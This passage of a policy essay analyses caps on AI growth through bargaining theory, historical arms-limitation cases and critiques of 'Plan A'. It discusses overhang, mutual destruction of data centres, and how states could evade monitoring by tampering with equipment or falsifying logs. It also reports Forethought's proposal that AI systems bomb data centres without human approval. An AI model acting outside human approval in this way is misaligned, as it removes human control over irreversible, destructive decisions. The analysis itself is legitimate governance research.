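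Kocher applies the argument to China's navy. A Chinese fleet able to operate around the world would take decades to bring benefits and would be easy to observe, so he expects the United States to be in a good position to deter China from building one. AI could shift power with much less warning, although capping its yearly growth would lengthen that warning.

### Losing ground by agreement

Economic growth changes the balance of power whether or not anyone consents. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examined the opposite case, in which power shifts only through concessions. In this model of bargaining over land, which Powell took up, smooth changes in strength never lead to war.

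Each year one state proposes a division of the territory, asking for the most the other would give up rather than fight. Fearon compares this to "salami tactics", in which a state takes one thin slice after another.

The slices can be very thin. Suppose the whole territory yields 1 a year and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. If a war would cost the responding state 4 and its discount factor is 0.95, then by Fearon's formula the proposer can take 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, or 1 percent of the territory, each year. If the two start with half each, the responding state loses all its territory in 50 years without a war.

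The weaker side loses ground more slowly here if it is patient. At a discount factor of 0.99, the yearly loss shrinks to 0.04 percent, and the process takes 1,250 years. A state that cares about the distant future resists small losses more firmly, because each one weakens it in all later talks. In Krainin's model, the same concern leads it to attack, because refusing a concession there does nothing to stop its rival's rise.

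How much a side loses depends on how strongly territory affects the chance of winning a war. Under what Fearon calls offence dominance, a small gain in territory greatly raises that chance, and the side that starts out clearly weaker loses everything or nearly everything. Under defence dominance, small gains matter less, and the two sides usually end up with roughly equal shares, whoever was ahead at first. The side making concessions becomes more determined as it goes, because its attachment to the remaining land grows faster than its power shrinks. Fearon finds much the same patterns under any bargaining procedure that lets both sides choose war, provided each would prefer war to some divisions of the territory.

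AI would have effects similar to offence dominance if a slightly better system gave its owner a much better chance of winning. If it mainly strengthened defences, small leads would matter less, and gradual bargaining would be more likely to end in a stable balance.

Whether the 50 years of slicing preserve bargaining room depends on what the declining state wants from the talks. In every one of those years both sides prefer a deal to war, which is all Powell's test requires. But the deals keep getting worse for the declining state, and the last one ends its independence. If a government wants a rate cap so that it can stay independent, talks of this kind don't guarantee that it will. They do let it avoid a war it might lose, and they give it decades in which its luck could change.

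Governments do not always give way as the model predicts. Fearon mentions Finland, which fought the Soviet Union in 1939, and Poland, which fought Germany the same year, although both could expect to lose. He suggests that small states may hope for help from another great power or want a reputation for resistance, and that their leaders may have different incentives from their citizens.

The peaceful result also fails if concessions come only in fixed units. However small the units are, if a rival is dissatisfied enough to go to war for one, a patient enough state will fight rather than give it up. One permitted training run or one large data centre might be such a unit.

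### Bargaining over future strength

The parties to a rate cap could also negotiate over growth itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state would let itself be attacked over strength it doesn't yet have when it could give up some of that strength in advance. In his two-period model, two states bargain in each period over both a territory and the military resources that will decide their chances in the next period. Every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

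In the worked example, a very patient declining state would rather fight than let its rival go from 0.30 to 0.75. If the rising state agrees to stop at 0.55, the declining state can keep up to 1 − 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, exactly what it could expect from a war. The rising state also does better by giving up part of its rise, because it can then expect 0.44 a year, against 0.24 if its rival attacked now.

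Chadefaux's best example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The United States had announced that it wanted a navy "second to none" and had the economy to overtake Britain, but it called the conference. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 placed the French and German coal and steel industries, which were sources of military power, under a common High Authority that could monitor them and impose fines. The Authority could not physically force a state to comply, but its monitoring would warn France early if Germany began to break the rules. Because Germany's economy could keep growing, the Community is a closer model for a rate cap than disarmament is.

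Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than they look. A state that expects a build-up to alarm its neighbours may quietly decide against it, leaving no negotiation for historians to record. This makes the theory harder to test, because peace without a visible bargain can count as support for it.

His model also ends after the second period. If there were a third year, the rising state might want to resume its growth from 0.55 to 0.75. The declining state would then not fight, because it could expect only 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 a year from a war and could keep up to 0.40 without one. But it can foresee this in the first year, when the whole rise of 0.45 is still ahead, and may decide to fight then. A promise to stop at 0.55 reassures it only if the limit is hard to lift later. A navy needs years to replace scrapped battleships, but a company that has only postponed a training run can start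 it the next day.

Chadefaux recognises a version of this problem. A state can give up ships and still become much stronger in the long run if its economy grows faster. He therefore looks at what happens when the same things make a state both rich and powerful.

### When states can't make that bargain

AI chips can earn money from customers or train systems with military value, so a rising state that limits its chips gives up income as well as strength. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and an American president might be equally unwilling to slow the growth of companies that make up a large part of the stock market just to reassure Beijing.

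In that case, a difference in patience can be enough to cause war. The declining state wants a large concession now to make up for its coming weakness. A patient rising state can make that concession because its growing power will let it recover the loss later, but an impatient one won't give up present benefits for future gains. Chadefaux shows that Fearon's peaceful result depends on both sides valuing the future equally.

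Chadefaux suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. A race in which the United States pulled steadily ahead of China would come close to that description. He offers the idea cautiously because a government's patience is hard to observe.

Third parties can also prevent a deal. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all the others. Chadefaux models three states, in which the middle one is growing and has to satisfy a declining neighbour on one side. Every concession to that neighbour weakens its position in talks with the neighbour on the other side. If those talks matter more to it, or if it would lose little by fighting the declining neighbour, it may choose war. The model leaves out alliances, which might change the result. A cap that bound only the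 United States and China would create a similar problem if another country were building powerful AI.

Domestic politics is another obstacle. Prime Minister Hamaguchi of Japan signed another naval agreement in London in 1930. Many right-wing politicians and much of the army considered it treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even a leader who wins support for a deal can't bind a successor who values weapons for their own sake.

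A state cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as experience, morale and knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this is less serious than it seems, because knowledge mostly multiplies the value of material resources, so a state can offset its knowledge by giving up more resources. Similarly, a government could offset better training methods by permitting fewer computing operations. Such fine adjustments fail when capability jumps, as it does when a state gets its first nuclear weapon.

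### How many rounds of talks still count

How much a rate cap helps depends on what the parties may change at each meeting. If they fix a 30-year schedule and never reopen it, Krainin's condition determines whether a patient rival will accept it. Yearly talks could still divide the benefits of AI but not alter the next year's balance of power. If each increase instead depended on the latest talks, the agreement would be closer to Chadefaux's model, and a slower pace would give the parties more chances to agree on a lasting limit.

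In the worked example, a very patient declining state has a reason to fight until its rival's chance reaches 0.50, when 0.25 of the rise is still to come. This covers the first two rounds of talks if the rise takes three steps, with the rival at 0.30 and then 0.45, and the first five rounds if it takes ten. In those rounds the rising state has good reason to accept a lower limit, because it might otherwise face a war. Afterwards, both sides know that the declining state would rather give way than fight.

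The declining state loses strength even while its threat of war remains credible. A war would give it an expected 0.56 a year in the first round but only 0.42 in the fifth, so it should press for a lasting limit early. The extra rounds give negotiators time to build up inspections, correct mistakes and learn what AI can do, but they don't restore the power that has already shifted.

The rule for what happens during a deadlock matters as much as the number of meetings. The rising side gains from stalling if growth continues, and its rival gains if growth stops. The parties could instead set a slower rate of growth for periods of deadlock, so that stalling would slow the rising side without giving its rival a complete halt.

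### The Anglo-German naval talks

Britain and Germany spent several years before the First World War discussing the pace of a naval build-up. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz had planned a German fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's, which he thought would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), Germany planned to build three large warships a year under its 1906 law and four a year under its 1908 law. Germans feared that Britain would strike before their fleet was ready, while many in Britain suspected that Germany was building faster than it admitted.

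| Date | What Britain wanted | What Germany wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | Slower German building and no further enlargement | To keep its fleet out of any talks | Britain greatly increased its own building in 1909 |
| 1909–1911 | A secure lead at lower cost | A political agreement in return for naval concessions | No agreement |
| Early 1912 | A smaller or slower German programme | A promise of neutrality in a European war | Germany enlarged its programme |
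| March 1912 to October 1913 | A year in which neither side started battleships | A political understanding first | Germany declined |

Woodward's standard history of the rivalry titles its chapters on the 1909 talks "Negotiations at Cross-Purposes", a description that also fits the later talks. Britain wanted to spend less while staying clearly ahead, and Germany would discuss its building programme only in exchange for a promise that Britain would stay out of a war on the continent.

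In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek a deal. Afterwards the two governments tried to draft a political agreement that Britain would give in exchange for a reduction or slowing of the German naval programme. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, concludes that only unconditional neutrality would have satisfied Germany, and that even a Liberal cabinet could not offer it. On March 18 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, rejected the closest thing to neutrality that Britain would promise. The talks had alarmed the British Foreign Office, where one senior official feared they would make Russia and especially France suspicious. This was Chadefaux's third-party problem, because reassuring Germany could have lost Britain its friends.

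On the same day, Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, publicly proposed a "naval holiday". If Germany dropped the three large warships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. Britain would match any German slowdown or cut with a proportionate reduction, but would build two ships for each one Germany added. In March 1913 he offered to give up four British ships for two German ones in the following year, and he repeated the idea that October. He estimated that Britain would save £12 million over three years and Germany £6 million.

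Churchill argued that a pause on both sides could not worsen Germany's relative position, but the purpose of the German programme was to improve it. Kaiser Wilhelm replied politely that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. According to figures from the historian John Maurer (2014), Britain launched 29 large warships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Tirpitz was aiming for 1.5 to 1. A pause would have preserved the British lead, much as equal percentage limits on AI would preserve the American one.

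Slower building alone would have had the opposite weakness, because Britain would have faced the same threat a few years later, once Germany completed the same fleet. Even a delay would have been hard for the German government to concede. In late 1913 the British naval attaché reported that the German public had come to believe in a navy of a particular size by a date fixed in law, and that going back on either the size or the date was practically impossible.

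Domestic politics worked against a deal on both sides. Bönker says Tirpitz could in effect veto any agreement, although successive chancellors and most civilian diplomats wanted one. Maurer reports that Tirpitz feared Churchill's offer might win support in parliament, where the Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party. A pause might also have put shipyard workers out of work. In April 1913, as the Press Association's *Britain and Germany* reported, Bethmann was asking for concrete proposals, while his diplomats privately told London they would rather not hear about the naval holiday again.

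In Britain, Conservatives called the plan unworkable and diplomats distrusted any negotiation with Germany. Historians disagree about how serious Churchill was. Maurer believes he meant it, as the German ambassador did at the time. Bönker thinks talk of naval holidays after early 1912 was purely propaganda. Churchill also needed the votes of Liberals who hated spending money on battleships, and an offer to Germany helped him persuade them to pay for more, so he may have wanted both the agreement and the credit for proposing it.

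The British and German governments did discuss a more modest step, an exchange of information between their navies. Captain Hugh Watson began promoting it after he arrived in Berlin as the new British naval attaché in August 1910, according to Seligmann (2024), in *Pulling Away from the Precipice*. An exchange could have reduced the fear of secret building without requiring either side to give up any ships, but it would not have settled how large the German fleet should become.

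The naval race between Britain and Germany ended mostly because Britain won it. Britain entered the First World War with 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, against Germany's 26. Chadefaux notes that between 1912 and 1914 both governments came to see some restraint as useful, because Britain kept matching German spending, which made that spending pointless. By the spring of 1914 even Tirpitz thought further increases would be counterproductive, although the Kaiser still wanted more ships.

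Under Powell's and Krainin's conditions, as used here, a declining state can only fight or accept what its rival offers. Britain could also build faster, and had the money to, so the failure of the talks didn't lead to a preventive war at sea. Bönker finds that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it poisoned relations and left German leaders in a panic about losing their place as a world power. The case is better evidence of why talks on pace fail than of what happens after they fail.

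In 1922 the United States, then the rising naval power, itself proposed the limits at Washington, and the resulting treaty included the other major navies. In 1912 Britain, the leading naval power, made the proposal, and Germany, the rising one, wanted a political promise that Britain could not give. The comparison suggests that an American offer to hold China to the same percentage growth would look to Beijing much as Churchill's naval holiday looked to Berlin, unless it came with something China valued more than the chance to catch up.

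## What happens when the agreement ends

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits on battleships lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan did not finish its first new battleship, the *Yamato*, until December 1941. Its rivals had years to respond because the treaty had kept Japan from building such ships earlier. An agreement on AI could end much more abruptly if it only restricted what people do with chips they already have, because a data centre that serves customers one week could be training a new model the next.

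An overhang consists of existing chips or methods that an agreement keeps developers from using. Suppose a cap lets the largest training run grow by 58 percent a year, while the stock of chips triples every year, as the world's AI compute roughly did in 2025. If the permitted run starts at the limit of what the chips can do, then after *n* years the chips could support a run (3/1.58)ⁿ times as large as the permitted one. If the agreement ended after five years, a developer could immediately start a run about 24 times as large as the cap had allowed.

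The table shows the size of the step for several rates of chip growth. It also shows how much one of two equal rivals would raise its chance of winning a war by using its idle capacity before the other did, assuming, as before, that each side's chance equals its share of their combined compute. The rate of 2.2 is an earlier estimate for OpenAI alone, from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The rate of 4 is roughly how fast OpenAI's compute grew in 2025, when the world's total tripled.

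| Yearly growth of the chip stock | Step available after five years | Rise in the first mover's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58× | none | 0 |
| 2.2× | 5× | 0.34 |
| 3× | 24× | 0.46 |
| 4× | 102× | 0.49 |

Without a cap, a side that grew fivefold in a year while its rival stood still would gain 0.33. The cap reduces that to 0.11 a year while it lasts, but in most of these cases its collapse produces a larger shift than the one the cap was meant to prevent. If both sides used their spare capacity on the same day, the balance between them would not change. Each side therefore has a reason to use its spare capacity first, as soon as it thinks the agreement is failing.

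A complete halt on training would leave a larger overhang, 243-fold after five years if chips kept tripling every year. If the parties had also banned two years' worth of improvements in methods, at threefold a year, whoever broke the ban would gain another factor of nine.

Plan A is meant to end before it breaks down. In Astral Codex Ten's account, governments give AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons once people are very certain the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040. People continue to run ordinary policy. A leader who wanted to abandon the agreement and race could then do much less harm, and if the systems judged that superintelligence would not be safe until 2100, the world could wait. The danger is that the agreement breaks down before the handover, when the world has already built a huge number of chips under Plan A.

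### Forethought's arithmetic

Plan A halts most progress in software around 2030, on the brink of an intelligence explosion, but the supply of chips keeps growing. Forethought's July 2026 critique compares this to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder.

The AI Futures Project's own figures have the world's compute growing by 0.7 OOMs a year from 2030 to 2033, which makes 2.1 OOMs, or roughly a hundredfold. One more year at that pace and six at about 0.2 OOMs add another 1.9, roughly a hundredfold again. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030. The group also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so

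speed-up = 5 to the power of the OOMs added.

Two orders of magnitude would make the explosion 25 times faster, and four would make it 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600. An explosion that would take a year with 2030 chips would take about two weeks if the agreement ended in 2033, and less than a day if it ended in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, described a slightly milder version of the problem to 80,000 Hours, in which countries that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033.

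Several of these figures are assumptions. The growth of compute is part of the scenario, and governments could choose a different path. The year-long explosion is a starting point for the comparison. The factor of five comes from the AI Futures Project's modelling, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The figure for 2040 assumes that this factor holds across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would be 4 times faster in 2033 and 16 times faster in 2040.

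The calculation also uses the whole world's compute, though a single country would have only part of it. The United States' share falls from about 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 percent to 20 percent. American compute would therefore have grown about 4,400-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. By the same formula, an explosion in the United States would run about 350 times faster than if it had started there in 2030, and one in China about 1,200 times faster. A Chinese explosion would have been five times slower than an American one in 2030 and would be about one and a half times slower in 2040.

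A commenter on Forethought's post objects that some research steps take time however many chips are available. For example, nobody can learn from a week-long experiment until the week is over. The table shows how much this matters for an explosion that would take a year without the extra compute.

| Share of the year that more chips can't shorten | Length after a breakdown in 2033 | Length after a breakdown in 2040 |
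|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1 percent | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5 percent | 32 days | 19 days |
| 20 percent | 85 days | 73 days |

Even a small share of unavoidable waiting removes most of the difference between 2033 and 2040. The objection changes the 2033 figure much less, and a month is still very little time for governments to agree on anything.

Another commenter doubts that today's kind of AI can set off an intelligence explosion, because developers have to retrain a model before it masters a hard new skill, and retraining is slow. The commenter still considers the chips dangerous, because a human or an AI may find a faster way for machines to learn at a time nobody can predict, and more chips could make the consequences worse.

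During the 2030s, more and more companies and countries also get enough chips to run a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. Forethought fears that a single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week and overpower everyone else, and that a government that suspects its rival of planning this will be tempted to do it first.

How much the overhang adds to the total danger depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But without the deal, a shortage of compute might prevent any explosion, with the risk of extinction at 10 percent. In that case Plan A would supply the missing compute, and a breakdown could leave the world much worse off than if nobody had signed it.

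### Data centres within the rival's reach

The AI Futures Project anticipated this problem and built a safeguard into the plan. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement took effect. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the threat of sabotage proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), but under Plan A the parties agree in advance to make their data centres easy to destroy.

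Kokotajlo describes two ways to disable the chips when the agreement ends, and would use both. Engineers could design new chips that stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the rival country. Since someone might hack that system, the parties would also build their new data centres in places the rival could easily seize. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China in Canada. If the rival's troops arrived, the staff would probably destroy the chips to prevent their capture, so the chips would still be unusable.

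Destroying a data centre in Northern Virginia would require firing missiles at the outskirts of Washington, which could start a world war. Kokotajlo hopes that seizing one in a third country would kill few people, though it would cost a great deal of money, but he admits that it could still lead to a world war.

The host countries would have to agree. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a sceptic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, especially since Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is one of the harder parts if the money is good enough. Kokotajlo would find another country, such as Mongolia, which has no AI industry. Mongolia could gain a share of the data centres, a view of what happens inside them and some power over both sides, since it too could destroy the data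 centres. Kokotajlo expects long arguments over who should have that power, and thinks the deal could plausibly fail because of them.

If one country broke the agreement, its rival would have to destroy that country's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres. If the factories survived, the country could quickly replace its chips, and if the robots survived, they could quickly build new factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the rival can destroy. Forethought points out that by the later 2030s this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

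### Whether the threat would work

The rival first has to notice a violation in time. Forethought thinks a few days' delay might be too long, because the explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its new models and methods to a safe place before losing its data centres. The violator would then start the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. A government planning this would begin by tampering with the monitoring equipment, and it might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in it. Forethought suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse to help with tampering, but researchers also need to study the monitoring's flaws to strengthen it.

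Kokotajlo's answer is to have research centres publish their activity as it happens. Monthly audits would leave a company weeks to break the rules, and a small group of officials might not recognise a dangerous experiment presented as safety research. Rival companies and foreign governments would read live logs with more expertise and a stronger motive to object. This would probably expose a company that drifted into something dangerous, but it would work less well against a state that had already learned to falsify the logs.

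Even accurate logs may not show clearly when to act. A critic of the AI Futures Project notes in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect incoming missiles, whereas warnings about AI would come from experts known for disagreeing with one another. The critic also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach the point of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives way. The critic compares this to the Cuban missile crisis and asks whether the plan is to repeat such a standoff regularly.

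One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose. He or she said that openness combined with the threat of destruction would be an improvement even if governments had to handle each case as it came, and that the group would welcome a better procedure. The critic expects governments to be reluctant to sign without one, because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies in return for protection against an uncertain one. A country whose economy depended less on AI might even destroy everybody's chips to gain an advantage.

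Once a government has decided to act, it also has to reach the violator's data centres. The violator could fly in troops to defend them and might have secretly disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism. Forethought proposes banning each side's forces from the region where its own data centres stand. This is harder to arrange with three powers. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could not stop a European violation without China's help, and it could do nothing about one that China and Europe had planned together. Plan A's two separate mechanisms help if one of them fails, but they don't remove this dependence on the third power.

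Forethought worries most that a government might not choose to destroy the chips. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, would here discourage the country responding to a violation. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. The economic damage would be certain and immediate, and the destruction might not help China win the race, because the United States would have saved its models and would have more chips in storage. As a small example of the politics involved, Forethought mentions that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

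Suppose a government thinks that losing its own data centres, factories and robots would be a fifth as bad as coming under the control of a rival or a hostile AI. It should accept that loss if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of coming under such control. If the loss would be half as bad, it should wait until the chance is above 50 percent. Under Plan A, the economy depends more on AI each year, so the threat to accept the loss becomes less believable as the overhang grows.

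Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wants the cost of destroying chips to be high, so that nobody does it over a tariff. Countries would be more likely to stop a project the more it frightened them, and would handle lesser worries through ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that a country could still gamble that the others won't act. A future American president who favours AI might announce that alignment is nearly solved and start an intelligence explosion. Other governments might think it would probably turn out well and decide not to wreck their economies over a small chance of disaster.

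He still prefers this to the present course, since the world would have had several more years to study the problem, and other governments would have held back only because they judged the risk fairly low. That defence depends on their judgement being right. Kokotajlo says his group worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous, and after such a mistake the extra chips would make events move faster.

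Forethought suggests that as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat much more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies, and human experts might disagree about the signal.

### Limiting chips instead of methods

Most of the overhang comes from Plan A restricting software while letting hardware grow. Forethought leans towards the reverse, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let methods improve slowly. If the agreement failed, developers could use their better methods at once, but they would need years to build more chips.

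This would also leave governments more options. If better methods turned out to be too dangerous, they could allow more chips later. Cutting back later would be harder, because they would have to persuade companies to scrap very expensive data centres and factories. Kokotajlo calls Forethought's approach "very reasonable" and says he would be very happy with it, but gives several reasons for his group's choice.

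Nobody can take back an algorithm once it is known, so every improvement in methods permanently raises what a given number of chips can do. Kokotajlo also suspects that the main danger comes from new kinds of AI, which may break existing safety techniques, and that larger versions of familiar systems are only slightly riskier. Forethought agrees that growth through compute is probably safer, since large models that reason in readable words are easier to check than smaller, more efficient ones that don't. But it expects that people will eventually have to make the smaller kind safe too, and would prefer to try while chips are still scarce.

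Extra chips can also make it practical to run AI more safely. Suppose the safest way to run an AI needs ten times as much compute. If the supply of chips grows tenfold in a year or two, companies can soon use that method without reducing their output, but if the supply is frozen, using it would cut their output to a tenth. A freeze would also prevent much of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

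Unlike new data centres, better methods can also leak to hidden projects. To counter this, Forethought proposes tightening security, favouring methods that work only on a very large scale, and designing software so closely around particular chips that it runs badly on others.

If governments limited both chips and methods, there would be little overhang of either kind, but researchers would not have better AI to help with alignment or more compute to spend on it. A hidden project would also face competitors that were not advancing, whereas under Plan A, Kokotajlo says, governments could adjust the speed of the open projects to keep them ahead of hidden ones.

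In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the commenter who had proposed destroying chips and chip factories was less worried about hidden projects than the group was. The commenter thought most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't buy new ones would shrink. The commenter also put the chance that spies would find a hidden project above 70 percent, and argued that a smarter AI would still need robots and factories to conquer anyone, and these would be conspicuous in a world that had few of them.

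The parties could also keep the permitted rate close to the growth of hardware, so that little capacity lies idle. If hardware capacity triples each year, they could let training runs triple too. But a side that tripled its compute while an equal rival stood still would exactly reach the one-year threshold in the earlier example. A cap this loose would prevent an overhang but do little to limit yearly power shifts.

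The parties could instead slow the production of chips to match a cap of 58 percent yearly growth. Chips in leading supercomputers have recently become about 1.6 times as fast each year. At that pace, better chips alone would use up the allowance, and the number in use could not grow. Customers would have much less computing power than they want, and chip makers would lose most of their planned expansion.

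Even so, the total stock of chips would grow a hundredfold in ten years, and none would be idle. If the agreement had also prevented an intelligence explosion during that time, the AI Futures Project estimates that the explosion could then run 25 times faster than it could have at the start.

| Approach | Growth of compute in ten years | Speed-up of an explosion from the added compute | Main cost |
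|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10,000× | about 600× | Peace depends on a threat that governments may not carry out |
| Chips and training runs both grow 58 percent a year | 100× | 25× | A severe shortage of chips |
| Chips frozen, methods improve slowly | none | none | Less readable AI, and methods that leak and can't be recalled |
| Chips and methods both frozen | none | none | Little help from AI with safety research, and few new benefits |

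The figures leave out better methods, which would make an explosion easier to start in the third case.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The July 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China is the best-known recent attempt to gain time with limits that expired on a schedule. American officials estimated that Iran could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal was meant to lengthen that time to at least a year for at least ten years.

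Iran reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It put the rest in storage, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could watch them. It sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. In return, Iran got relief from economic sanctions.

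The main limits on the number of centrifuges were to last ten years, and the limits on enrichment level and stockpile size were to last fifteen. Some inspections would continue longer, and Iran promised never to seek a nuclear weapon.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the expected nuclear deal would pave Iran's way to the bomb, because nearly all the restrictions would end in about a decade whatever Iran did in the meantime. He wanted the powers to tie the restrictions to Iran's conduct instead of dates, and to keep them until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening Israel.

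President Barack Obama accepted part of the criticism. In an NPR interview that April, he said a more relevant fear was that by years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges and need almost no time to make material for a bomb. But he said the United States would know far more about the programme by then, and a future president would have every option he had. His supporters argued that Iran could reach the same point much sooner without a deal.

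President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect, and restored American sanctions. He objected to the expiry dates, among other things, and said that Iran could soon be on the verge of a bomb even if it fully complied. IAEA inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but good verification was not enough to save the agreement.

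Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded both the permitted stockpile and the permitted level of enrichment. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the time needed to make one bomb's worth of material had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. That was at most a fifth of the time needed before the deal. Iran would still have needed more time to turn the material into a working weapon.

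Advanced centrifuges explain more of this than the old machines in storage do. The deal had let Iran do limited research on better models, and after 2019 it installed large numbers of them. Iran's engineers had also kept their knowledge, which could not be shipped to Russia as the enriched uranium had been.

Talks on restoring the deal began in Vienna in April 2021 and failed the following year. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. President Joe Biden had no way to bind his successors, so the commitment problem arose on the stronger side, the United States.

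By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the IAEA's measure, that would have been enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before another round of talks between Iran and the United States, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Inspectors lost access to the damaged sites and could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

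Britain, France and Germany also had to decide whether to bring back United Nations sanctions before their power to do so under the deal, which was due to expire in October 2025, ran out. They began the process in August, and the sanctions returned in September. In February 2026, with new talks under way, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

### Where the comparison holds

Both sides of the 2015 dispute can find support in these events. The deal lengthened the warning time, and Iran stayed within its main limits as long as the United States took part. But the deal left the long-term question open, and the two governments did not settle it in the time they had gained. Because the United States withdrew, nobody saw what would have happened if the limits had expired as planned. The case is therefore better evidence about an early collapse than about a schedule that runs its full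 course.

Iran's case supports both Kokotajlo's point that knowledge is hard to take back and Forethought's preference for removing physical capacity while an agreement is working. After sending most of its enriched uranium away, Iran had to enrich more, and governments had several years of warning while it did so, but they would have no such warning with chips already in customers' data centres.

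Under the Iran deal, only Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the United States could restore sanctions with a presidential order. A cap on the growth of AI capability could instead bind both the United States and China. If either left, its rival would have a reason to resume faster development too. That should make leaving less attractive, unless one side thinks it could win the race that follows.

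Scientists also know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so governments could express the danger as the number of months a country would need to enrich that much. But nobody knows how much compute or which methods would produce a decisive advantage in AI. Chips, unlike stored centrifuges, earn money during the agreement, so companies will press for more chips throughout it.

The United States and Israel could bomb Iran without fearing nuclear retaliation. Neither the United States nor China could attack the other without that fear, which is why Plan A tries to make it possible to destroy data centres without killing anyone. The two countries would also have much less time to decide. Iran took more than three and a half years after first breaking the limits to get within 12 days of having enough material for a bomb. If Forethought's figure for 2033 is right, an AI power could complete an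 intelligence explosion in about two weeks.
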